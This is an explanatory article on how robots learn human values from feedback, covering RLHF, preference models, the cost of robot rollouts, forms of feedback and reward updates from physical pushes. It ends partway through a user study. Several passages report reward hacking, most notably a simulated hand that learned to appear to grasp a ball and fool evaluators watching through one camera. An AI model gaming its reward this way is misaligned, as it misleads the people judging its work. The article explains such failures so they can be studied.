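# Learning human values for robots from feedback on physical actions

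## What does it mean to learn values from human feedback?

Learning from human feedback is a way of giving a machine its goal. Engineers collect people's reactions to what the machine does, such as a preference between two attempts, a rating, a demonstration, or a hand stopping a robot's arm. An algorithm fits a numerical score to those reactions, and further training pushes the machine's behaviour toward higher scores. Training by trial and error toward a higher reward is called reinforcement learning. The best-known version of learning from feedback, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped produce ChatGPT and later chatbots, but much of the early work used simulated cars and robots, and video games.

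### A robot arm and a cup of coffee

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee from a kitchen counter to a table where someone is sitting. Many times a second, it reads its joint angles and camera images (together, the state) and sends a command to its motors (the action). The policy is the rule that picks the action, and in current robots it is usually a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions, so the arm can move differently when it encounters the same state again.

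A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one full attempt, from the counter to the table. The policy only partly determines it, because coffee can slosh and people can reach for the sugar. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the probability of each change in the world that followed.

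A reward function gives a trajectory a number, with higher numbers for better trajectories. For the cup, an engineer might write one that subtracts 0.3 points for every second the trip lasts and another 1.1 for every second the cup leans far enough to risk a spill. A slow trip of ten seconds with the cup level scores −3. A quick trip of six seconds, with the cup leaning for two of them, scores −1.8 − 2.2 = −4, so the slow trip scores higher. Duration and tilt are features, the measurable aspects of behaviour that a reward function can take into account. A reward model does the same job as a reward function, but a computer fits its numbers to human feedback instead of a person writing them by hand.

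### Why people judge more easily than they specify

The engineer's 0.3 and 1.1 are hard to choose, because few people could say how many seconds of waiting are as bad as one second of leaning. The list of features is also too short, since the arm gets no penalty for passing hot coffee over the person's lap. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes what a good reward for setting a table would have to cover: where the cutlery ends up, how carefully the robot handles fragile plates, how fast it works, and whether people nearby feel comfortable, which rules out motions that point a knife at someone.

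*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of robot tasks for which it is hard to write a reward. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Adding bonuses to guide learning can make this worse. If an arm is too slow to learn to put a cup on a table, an engineer might add a small bonus for each second the cup spends near the table. An arm that hovers over the table forever then collects more reward than one that puts the cup down. This is called reward hacking, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the problem to such bonuses, which reward behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no worth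 in itself.

A reward can work and still conflict with people's preferences. In a study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of behaviour with the written reward displayed above each clip. For one kind of pair, most of them chose the lower-scoring clip even though they could see the scores, because the higher-scoring motion looked clumsy or indirect. This example doesn't measure how often such disagreements occur.

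One of the core intuitions behind RLHF, according to Lambert, is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. With robots, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) noted in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people find it difficult to demonstrate the motion of an arm with many joints, or to say how much numerical reward a motion deserves. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, especially on simulated robot tasks.

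Demonstrations have further problems, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Many different rewards can explain the same demonstration, the learner has trouble surpassing its teacher, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. Comparisons have problems too. If one trip with the cup is faster and the other is safer, it is not obvious which is better, and Torne and colleagues argue that a single overall verdict on a long task is often ambiguous for this reason.

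### RLHF, step by step

RLHF collects comparisons, fits a reward model to them, then trains the policy to score well on that model. Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in a continuous loop.

**Collecting comparisons.** A person watches two short recordings and picks the better one. In the 2017 experiments, the clips lasted one to two seconds. Contractors read a task description of a sentence or two, then took three to five seconds to judge each pair. They could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data.

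**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is usually a neural network that gives a number to each step of a trajectory. Something has to connect those numbers with people's choices, and the standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Here R_A and R_B are the rewards of trajectories A and B, each summed over the whole trajectory. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding 100 to the reward of every trajectory would not change it, and a score of −3 is meaningful only when compared with other scores. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the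 other.

With the engineer's numbers, the level coffee trip scores −3 and the leaning one −4, so the prediction is that 73 people in 100 would choose the level trip. If 88 do, the penalty of 1.1 for leaning may be too small. Raising it to 1.6 lowers the leaning trip's score to −5, which widens the gap to 2 and makes the prediction match. But keeping the leaning penalty at 1.1 and cutting the time penalty from 0.3 to 0.05 per second would match just as well. One pair of trajectories isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, so the method needs many different pairs.

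Fitting the model means finding the reward numbers that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, the fitting procedure minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice. A model that predicts 88% for A incurs a loss of 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B, so the loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap in reward.

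**Training the policy.** The reward model can score any trajectory, even one that no person has watched, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-scoring trajectories more likely. Most of the saving in human time comes from this step. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their simulated worlds, yet with 700 comparisons the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true, hand-written reward. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour, although the researchers had no hand-written reward for a backflip. They gave the backflip feedback themselves, so the result is little evidence of how well untrained users would do.

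The scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from behaviour that people have compared. If nobody has judged an arm that swings the cup overhead, the model's score for that swing is a guess. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes helps. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all their comparisons at the beginning, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

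RLHF on a language model starts from a policy that is already capable and adds a penalty for moving away from it. Training maximises the predicted reward minus a coefficient times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. For the coffee arm, a smaller coefficient would let the motions move further from the ones it began with in order to increase the predicted reward. The simulated robots of 2017 began with random policies, so they had no starting behaviour worth preserving.

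### How rational is the person giving feedback?

Bradley-Terry is a special case of a broader assumption about people, the noisily rational model (many papers write "Boltzmann-rational"). It holds that people choose better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially in reward:

P(choosing c) = exp(β·R_c) / (the sum of exp(β·R) over all the options)

The parameter β represents how rational the person is. The person chooses at random when β is zero and always picks the best option in the limit as β goes to infinity. With two options and β = 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. If the two options' rewards differ by 1, the predicted probability of choosing the better option is 62% at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1, and 88% at β = 2.

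*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that this formula can cover many kinds of human behaviour. Applying it requires the set of options the person chose from and a rule that turns each option into a robot trajectory. In a comparison, the person chooses between two options. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. Switching the robot off is a choice between the trajectory it was about to complete and one in which it stays still. If someone hits the switch while the cup is tilting over a laptop, the robot can infer that its planned trajectory had a lower reward than staying still. The same reasoning extends to a push on the arm. Because every kind of feedback is evidence about the same reward, a robot can combine them all in one calculation.

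A demonstration doesn't show what else the person could have done, so the robot has to assume what the alternatives were. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong assumption can lead the robot to infer the wrong reward.

The value of β also matters. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating it is particularly harmful. A robot that overestimates β can mistake a shaky demonstration for an expert one and interpret the shakiness as something the person wanted. The paper also found that a noisily rational model with a fitted β can approximate many known human biases. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard approaches still use a single fixed β for all feedback.

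Another, more basic reason to doubt the formula is that it implies adding a third option never changes the relative odds of the first two, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a person is equally likely to guide the arm left or right around a vase. If we add a second left-hand path one centimetre from the first, the formula gives a two-in-three chance of going left, though nothing about the person has changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this property among the model's theoretical attractions, but it seems like a drawback for robot paths, where near-duplicates are common. The paper also urges researchers to look for alternatives, such as the random-utility models common in marketing research. For now the noisily rational model remains the default, mostly because it is simple and works tolerably well.

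### From simulated robots to language models

Learning from human ratings predates deep learning's success in video games. Kaufmann and colleagues date the modern form to 2011, when two groups independently proposed preference-based reinforcement learning, which replaced numerical rewards with judgments such as "this one is better than that one". In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues applied such comparisons to simulated driving. Their algorithm generated pairs of trajectories, choosing each pair so that the answer would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible, and they tested it with people. The same year, Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks, without hand-written features.

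Researchers extended learning from human feedback to language in 2019. According to Lambert, the standard method dates from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that learned from human comparisons of written answers, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

Lambert, writing in late 2026, describes preference tuning as now one of several stages in training text models. Another is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Lambert also reports that AI judges supply preference data for less than a cent per judgment, while a human judgment costs a dollar or more. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge assesses separately and combines into one reward.

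*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) raises concerns about the assumptions carried over when reinforcement learning was applied to language models. The optimisation methods came from control engineering, where success is usually clear, as when a pole either stays balanced or falls over. Human preferences have no such end point, and they drift over time. The paper therefore treats a reward model as a target for optimisation and not as an accurate picture of human values. The same caution applies to robots when they are judged on more than whether they completed a task, such as delivering a cup.

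### Success, preferences and values

This question is harder to answer because "value" and "reward" are both ambiguous. In reinforcement learning, a "value" is an estimate of future reward, but Lambert points out that RLHF papers also use the word in its moral sense, without always making clear which sense is meant. "Reward" can refer to task success, to a user's preference about how the robot does the task, or to values such as safety, dignity and fairness.

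When a robot brings someone a cup of coffee, the task succeeds if the cup ends up on the table with the coffee still in it, which a camera can more or less check. Preferences are about how the robot does the task. One user wants the coffee quickly, and another wants the arm to move slowly and keep its distance. Neither is wrong, and asking a user to compare motions is a sensible way to find out which they prefer.

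Values are harder to learn from feedback because they are supposed to hold even when the user would rather ignore them. A user in a hurry may well prefer the trip that swings hot coffee over a toddler's head. The comparison records that choice, and the reward model then scores the dangerous path higher. Dignity matters too. If a person cannot hold a cup, pushing it to their lips without waiting for a nod disregards their dignity. Fairness may not be visible in any single trajectory, so comparing two short clips will not reveal whether the robot always serves the same person first over many trips.

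Most robot research measures task success and, less often, preferences. Torne and colleagues observe that binary success labels show little beyond whether the robot completed the task, and that learned progress scores, including some derived from pretrained language models, ignore how the robot did it. In their method, people compare two full attempts along dimensions they can name themselves, such as speed or carefulness, and a single reward model takes the dimension's name as part of its input. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this method outperformed methods that used success labels or overall comparisons by 38 percentage points. This result is good evidence for asking about preferences one at a time. It is much weaker evidence about values because, even when "safety" is one of the dimensions, each annotator decides what the word means while watching a recording, and the annotator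 may not be the person near the robot.

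## How does judging a robot's actions differ from judging text?

A judge can read a chatbot's answer directly. A robot policy produces motor commands, and a judge can't tell from a list of joint movements whether the robot will succeed in delivering a cup of coffee. The robot has to carry out the commands first, and the same commands can have different results if the cup is fuller or someone has moved the table. So people judge a rollout, which is a recorded attempt by a policy, and its outcome depends on both the policy and the physical conditions.

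| | Chat text | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | Words that a judge can read directly | Motor commands whose outcome depends on the world |
| Time per sample | Seconds, with many copies running at once | Often a minute or more on each robot |
| Reset between trials | None | A person or the robot has to put everything back |
| What the judge sees | The whole answer | The view from a few cameras, or from one spot in the room |
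| Is the judge the person affected? | Often not in training; in use, people read answers to their own questions | Often not in training; in use, the motion can also affect bystanders |
| Effect of a bad sample | None if nobody acts on it | Any damage comes before the judgment |

The contrast is sharpest with chat. A language model that works as a software agent can delete files, send emails or transfer money, and some of those actions are as final as a broken cup. Developers can at least test such an agent on a copy of a computer and restore the copy afterwards. There is no equivalent for a kitchen, short of a simulation. (How a robot can learn without causing damage is the subject of a later section.)

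### Why the rollouts cost more than the labels

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that most of the resources needed for human feedback in robotics go into producing the rollouts rather than labelling them. Feedback on text is easy to scale, they argue, because developers can run many copies of a language model in parallel, its output is ready to judge as soon as it appears, and annotators anywhere can compare the logged answers. People can also compare recordings of robots online, but every recording requires a robot, a scene and real time, and they see "no universally good substitute" for running the actions on hardware.

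Much of the time in a robot comparison goes into setting up the scene and running the policies. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set up a network of evaluators at seven universities who compare robot policies on tasks of their own choosing. An evaluator arranges the objects in front of the arm, writes an instruction and runs one policy. The evaluator then puts the scene back as closely as possible and runs the other, without knowing which policy is which. After both attempts, the evaluator gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, records a preference between them and writes a reason. The study gathered 612 comparisons. It required 4,284 attempts because the researchers also ran all seven policies on every task to get a reference ranking.

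*RoboArena* doesn't give a time per comparison, but *RoboDojo* (2026), another benchmark, allows a rough estimate. It reports 180 physical trials in 202 minutes, including resets, and presents this as relatively fast. That is about 67 seconds per trial, so the two attempts in a comparison would take more than two minutes. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors needed three to five seconds to judge a pair of clips, although the clips were very short.

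The simulated backflip from those experiments is a more extreme example. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the work, the judging took less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The simulator ran much faster than real time. A physical robot would have needed almost three days of continuous attempts and would have fallen in most of the early ones.

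Failed attempts can take longer than successful ones, because a robot that misses its grasp often keeps trying until time runs out. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, built a low-cost arm that moves a cube into a tray and then back out, so that each task resets the other. In their first session, successful attempts took 18 to 40 seconds, while failures could run to the limit of 48 and took up 56% of the execution time. That session had only 11 attempts, and in three later sessions under the same rule, failures took 27% of the time. A person still had to step in whenever the cube ended up out of reach.

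Longer tasks are harder to reset because they can go wrong in more places. A robot storing a lemon in a drawer might drop it on the table, or put it in the drawer but leave the drawer open. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Rollout to Reset*, found that resetting 100 such attempts by hand took 88 minutes of an operator's time. Their automated system, in which a language model plans the reset as a series of learned skills, cut this to an estimated 24 minutes but lengthened each cycle from 53 to 121 seconds. It restored the scene in 76% of attempts, and a person had to deal with the rest.

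Instead of running rollouts on a real robot, a computer could generate them with a learned world model, which predicts what the robot's cameras would show if it carried out a given series of actions. *WoVR+* (2026) compared success rates in generated and real rollouts for six combinations of task and policy, with 120 rollouts of each kind per combination, and found a correlation of 0.97. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that policies trained inside its world model succeeded 20 percentage points more often on a real robot than the policies they started from. These strong results suggest that the cost argument of Tian and colleagues will weaken with time.

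A high correlation across six success rates means that the model ranks policies well, but any one imagined video can still be wrong, and a person giving feedback has to rely on individual videos. In tests against a physics simulator, *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier world models tended to show a completed task after a failed grasp, so a judge who watched such a video would approve a failure. *DreamTrue*'s model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, which still leaves room for many false successes.

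### What the judge sees, and who the judge is

The best-known example of a camera view misleading evaluators comes from the 2017 work, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. From a single camera angle, a hand between the camera and the ball looks much like a hand holding the ball. Evaluators approved of this behaviour, so training produced a policy that only appeared to grasp. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators estimate depth.

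The robot was rewarded for what looked good on video, and hovering in front of the ball was probably easier to learn than grasping it, so the behavior doesn't require any intention to deceive. A physical robot allows a better remedy, since a judge in the room can walk around the table and a second camera is cheap. Text has a similar problem, because a fluent answer can hide a factual mistake. But the whole answer is on the page for anyone to check, while a video may not contain the evidence at all.

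Video also leaves out force, temperature and touch. Tian and colleagues point out that people judge many robot failures accurately without these signals. That seems right for nuts spilled beside a plate, but less so for a gripper pressing on someone's arm. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people gave similar feedback on simple tasks whether they watched recordings or met the robot in person. Extending that finding to feeding or lifting would be risky, and the paper's own study deliberately left out feeding and handovers.

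Often the judges are not the people the robot will affect. Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 250 people online to rate videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, gesturing as it spoke. They used the ratings to retrain the language model that writes Pepper's movements. Online raters can reasonably judge whether a wave looks friendly, but they are less suited to judging whether the arm comes too close, since none of them was standing in front of it. Paid raters of text also judge answers to questions they never asked, but a chat answer mostly reaches the person who requested it, while a robot's path through a kitchen also affects anyone standing at the sink.

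### Forms of feedback and their costs

Rollouts take a lot of resources, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible from each one. People can give a robot several kinds of feedback that have no close counterpart in chat, such as pushing its arm.

Comparisons take little effort from the person but provide little information. Choosing one of two trajectories supplies at most one bit, so the backflip's 900 comparisons supplied at most 900 bits. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe comparisons as a low-effort channel because the robot generates the options and the person only has to pick one.

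Answering many questions can be exhausting even when each one is easy. Shankar and colleagues tested three ways of asking ten adults with paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave. Comparing every pair of settings required 153 questions, and participants finished about 41 within the 30-minute limit. A questionnaire took them about four minutes and open-ended comments about six. Algorithms like the one from Sadigh and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by selecting only informative ones, but Shankar and colleagues argue that even these are too demanding for this group. They wanted to cover every pair because preferences can depend on combinations of settings. For example, someone may like a fast robot and a silent robot, yet find a fast, silent robot startling.

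**Ratings** can show how good an attempt was, which a comparison can't, and they need only one rollout. But people use scales differently, so one user's "slow" may be another's "medium". A thumbs-up or thumbs-down avoids some of this inconsistency but gives less information.

**Demonstrations** convey much more than comparisons because they show an entire solution, but they also take more work. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports that a short remotely operated demonstration takes about 48 seconds of human time, including the reset. The total labour can be much greater than the recorded time. For *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators spent 64 person-hours collecting 600 demonstrations that contained 24 hours of motion, and the rest of their time went on preparation, resets and breaks.

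**Corrections**, such as a push on the robot's arm, show where the robot went wrong and which direction would be better. The person has to be within reach of the arm or control it remotely, and has to react while it is still moving. The next section explains how a robot can use a push to update its reward.

Pressing a stop button takes almost no effort, but someone has to be watching the robot. A stop is evidence against the planned motion, but it doesn't show what the robot should have done instead, or which of several things alarmed the person.

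With **speech**, a person can name the feature that matters, as in "keep the cup further from the laptop". Software then has to convert "further" into centimetres. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), users who tried both methods found such comments more time-efficient than comparisons, even though they had to type the comments. However, they found comparisons more convenient. In the study with paralysed adults, open-ended comments were less demanding than comparisons on every measure of workload.

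**Physiological signals** require no deliberate response. When people see a robot make a mistake, their brains often produce a characteristic electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) trained a classifier to estimate the probability of this response and gave a simulated arm more reward when the probability was low. The classifier was 70% to 90% accurate for most of the 12 people. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% with a detailed hand-designed reward and none with a reward based only on success and collisions.

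Kim calls the first two results comparable, which is generous given the 15-point gap, although both varied widely between runs. The brain recordings came from an earlier experiment whose participants never saw this arm. The result shows that a reward this noisy can still help a robot learn, but not whether the method works with someone watching the robot it is training. That person would have to wear a cap of electrodes, and the signal would indicate that something seemed wrong but not what.

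### Treating all feedback as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan's reward-rational choice, introduced in the previous section, treats each of these forms of feedback as a choice from a set of options, so they can be combined despite their apparent differences. The rule that turns an option into a trajectory is called the grounding.

| Feedback | Options the person had | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
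| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The chosen trajectory has the higher reward |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Up or down | The attempt was better, or worse, than the person expected |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The demonstration beats the alternatives |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The path after this push beats the paths after other pushes |
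| Stop | Stop or do nothing | Freezing on the spot beats carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Trajectories that fit these words beat those that fit other words |

Jeon and colleagues base the thumbs-down row on experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. An algorithm that treats each thumbs-down as a fixed penalty would therefore make mistakes as the robot improves. A slightly wobbly delivery might earn approval on the first day and a complaint a month later, though the person's preferences haven't changed.

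A robot can learn more from an instruction by considering what else the person could have said. If someone says "don't carry the cup over the laptop", a robot could obey by never moving. But the person could have told it to stay still and didn't, so the robot can infer that it should still deliver the coffee. Jeon and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the state of a room before the robot does anything. If a carpet is spotless and there is a paved path beside it, people have probably been avoiding the carpet, and the robot should too.

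A robot combines different forms of feedback by multiplying their probabilities under each candidate reward. This assumes that each piece of feedback is independent of the others once the reward is known. A tired user would violate this assumption, because one careless answer makes another careless answer more likely.

A robot can use the same mathematics to choose which kind of feedback to ask for. It estimates how much each kind would reduce its uncertainty and, if needed, subtracts a penalty for the burden on the person. In Jeon and colleagues' simulated environments, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) offers a proof that helps explain why comparisons were better later. A demonstration or correction provides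 evidence only about trajectories with the same starting point, while a comparison can rank any two trajectories. One demonstration usually rules out more rewards than one comparison, but a large enough set of comparisons can narrow the possibilities further than any number of demonstrations.

A more speculative proposal is to treat the form of feedback as evidence too. If someone switches the robot off when they could have nudged its arm, Jeon and colleagues suggest, the robot can infer that a nudge would not have been enough. This inference is easy to get wrong, since the person may have pressed the button because it was closer, or because they can't lift their arm. From the form of feedback used by people in the paralysis study, a robot would learn more about their bodies than about the reward. It would need a decent model of the effort each option takes before it could learn much from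 a person's choice.

### Does it matter who starts the feedback?

The options and groundings leave out timing, which matters when the person has other work to do. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) took up this problem in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They first looked for studies of robots that learn from people's feedback, and included 20 of 199 records from 2020 to 2025. To qualify, a study had to involve real participants and measure effects on both the robot and the person.

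Half of the 20 studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and the participants in the few large studies did not represent the people who would use the robots. The studies often counted how much feedback people gave, but only one measured trust and only one measured whether people felt safe. The review missed some relevant work because it used strict criteria and a single database, as its authors acknowledge, but it fairly indicates how thin the evidence is.

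In their own virtual reality experiment, participants sorted crates by colour in a workshop while a humanoid robot brought new crates and took the sorted ones to a conveyor belt. Participants also judged the robot's behaviour by answering "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For 21 people, the question appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to the belt. Another 23 could open it at any time by pressing a button.

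Prompted participants gave more feedback than those who started it themselves (an average of 9.2 items against 5.2), and more of it was positive (93% against 78%). A rough calculation from these averages suggests that people who started the feedback themselves made nearly twice as many complaints. Their feedback also matched perceived safety more closely, as measured by a questionnaire after the session. The estimated difference was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so an effect is likely but its size is very uncertain. Weaker evidence suggested that self-started feedback also reflected how close the robot had come to hitting the person.

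The DLR experiment found no credible difference in workload when people gave feedback on their own initiative. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that such feedback takes extra attention, because people have to notice for themselves when something is worth reporting. The experiment did find a different drawback, which was that four of the 48 people who completed the session gave no feedback at all and had to be excluded. A robot that waits for complaints could easily mistake such silence for approval.

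Coroiu and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about the results from the prompted group. Each prompt arrived just after the robot finished a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood. The wording may also have mattered, because the robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was technically "sufficient" even when it felt too close. A question about comfort might have drawn more complaints. The experiment doesn't show that prompts are worse in general. A prompt straight after a close pass might work much better than one after every third crate.

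The participants all came from within DLR, and the robot was virtual, so it couldn't hurt anyone. The robot also didn't learn from the feedback, because the game engine's standard navigation software controlled it throughout. The feedback that participants started themselves looks like better training data, but nobody has yet fitted a reward to it and checked whether people feel safer around the resulting robot.

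## How does a push on a robot's arm reveal what a person wants?

Suppose the arm is carrying the coffee cup high above the table. The person sitting there worries that the cup will smash if it slips, so they push the arm down. Most robots designed to work near people give way to the push but return to their old path as soon as the person lets go.

They do this because of impedance control, the most common method for robots that people may touch. It makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper attached it to its planned path:

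motor command = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

K is the spring's stiffness and B is the damping strength. A low K makes the arm easy to push aside, which is safer for anyone in its way. But a push never changes the planned path, so a person who wants the cup lower has to hold the arm down for the rest of the trip.

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argued that this wastes information. People often push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence that the robot planned its path with the wrong reward. The arm in the paper still gives way like a spring, but it also uses the push to revise its reward and then replans, so the cup stays low after the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gave a fuller derivation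 and reported a second user study.

### From a push to a new reward

The method assumes that the person judges a path by a weighted sum of its features:

R(path) = w₁F₁(path) + w₂F₂(path) + …

F₁ is the first feature, such as closeness to the table, added up along the path, and the weight w₁ is how much that feature matters to the person. The robot can measure the features but has to estimate the weights.

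A push acts at one moment and one place, while the reward scores a whole path. The robot therefore needs a guess at the path the person had in mind, and it gets one by bending its own planned path in the direction of the force:

intended path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × force

The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbors, so pushing down at one point smoothly lowers the points around it, like pressing on an elastic band with its ends pinned. Without this link, the push would move only one point, and a cup the robot was carrying would drop and jump back up, which the person wouldn't want.

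The next step applies the noisily rational model to the intended path, with one addition. Large changes take effort, so the model subtracts a penalty for distance from the planned path:

P(intended path, given the weights) ∝ exp(R(intended) − λ × distance²)

Turning this into a true probability means dividing by a total over every path the person could have intended, which is too slow to compute while the arm is moving. Losey and colleagues use a standard approximation, Laplace's method, which leaves:

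P ≈ exp(R(intended) − R(planned) − λ × distance²)

The weights that best explain the push are therefore those that score the intended path far above the planned one. Taken alone, this rule would make the weights grow without limit, because doubling every weight doubles the gap. So the robot also starts from a prior, a bell curve centred on its old weights, which makes large changes less plausible. The distance penalty doesn't depend on the weights and drops out. What remains is to find the weights w that maximise:

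w · (F(intended) − F(planned)) − ‖w − old weights‖² / 2a

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

new weights = old weights + a × (F(intended) − F(planned))

The robot raises the weight on a feature if the intended path has more of it than the planned path, and lowers the weight if it has less. The step size a comes from the width of the bell curve. When a is large, one push can overturn the robot's starting weights, but when a is small, the person has to push repeatedly.

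Finally, the robot searches for the path with the highest reward under the new weights, and the spring pulls the arm towards that path instead. The loop repeats at every timestep while the person is pushing, so one push produces a series of updates.

For a worked example, treat the push as a single update. The robot has two features, closeness to the table and how upright the cup is, and starts with weights of 0 and 0.5. The person presses the arm down, which raises closeness by 0.4. Their hand also tilts the gripper a little, which lowers uprightness by 0.1. With a = 0.5:

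- closeness to the table: 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2
- cup upright: 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.45

Under the old weights, the person's path scored 0.05 below the robot's own. Under the new weights, it scores 0.035 above the robot's path (0.08 gained for closeness, 0.045 lost for tilt), so they now favor carrying the cup lower. The new weights also reward keeping the cup upright slightly less, a change the person never wanted.

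Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted a robot to stop carrying coffee over a laptop, and compared a robot that learned a reward from the pushes with one that only bent its path. Bending the path fixed only the stretch near each push, so the simulated person had to make more corrections and work harder. The robot that learned a reward avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The learned weights also apply to other objects, so after a push away from one obstacle, the robot keeps further from a second obstacle that it hasn't reached yet.

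### What the real-time version gives up

In principle, there is a best possible response to a push. The person's weights are a hidden part of the situation, each push is a clue about them, and the robot should choose its movements with all of this in mind. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Solving one exactly for an arm with seven joints is far too slow, so Losey and colleagues make four approximations:

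- The robot acts as if it will know the true weights at the next timestep. This separates learning from movement (the "QMDP" approximation), but it means the robot never moves in a particular way just to find out what the person wants.
- It keeps a single best estimate of the weights and discards the rest of the probability distribution.
- It plans and compares whole trajectories, where the exact solution would need a policy covering every state.
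- It uses Laplace's method for the total over possible paths.

Losey and colleagues tested how much these approximations worsen the results, using a problem small enough for a more exact method. In it, a point moved in a plane, and the one unknown weight could only be 0 or 1. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the fast method had a normalised regret (reward lost relative to the ideal path) of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a method that used only the first approximation. The difference is modest, but a test on such a simple problem can't measure how it grows with more features.

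Bending a path also changes where the arm goes but not when it gets there, so a person who wants the same route at half the speed has no good way to convey that. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that learning preferences about timing would require interpreting the push differently.

Using only a single best estimate of what the person wants causes a different problem. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot away from a laptop that happens to be near a table. The robot learns to avoid both and treats the two conclusions as equally certain, even though the person may have been happy for it to cross the table.

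Their solution replaces the fixed step size a with a Kalman filter, which engineers also use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter updates the weights in much the same way but also records how uncertain each one is. A robot could then be confident about the laptop's weight but unsure about the table's. While the person is still there, it can choose a starting position from which the next correction would resolve its uncertainty about the table. Once they have left, it can take a route that avoids the table. Losey and O'Malley demonstrated this in simulation.

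### Does learning from pushes help the person?

In their first user study, Bajcsy and colleagues compared the learning robot with ordinary impedance control. Ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, worked with a seven-joint arm that carried a cup and made one mistake per task. It tilted the cup, carried it too high, or moved it over a laptop. Each person tried every task twice with each controller, and the researchers varied which controller came first.

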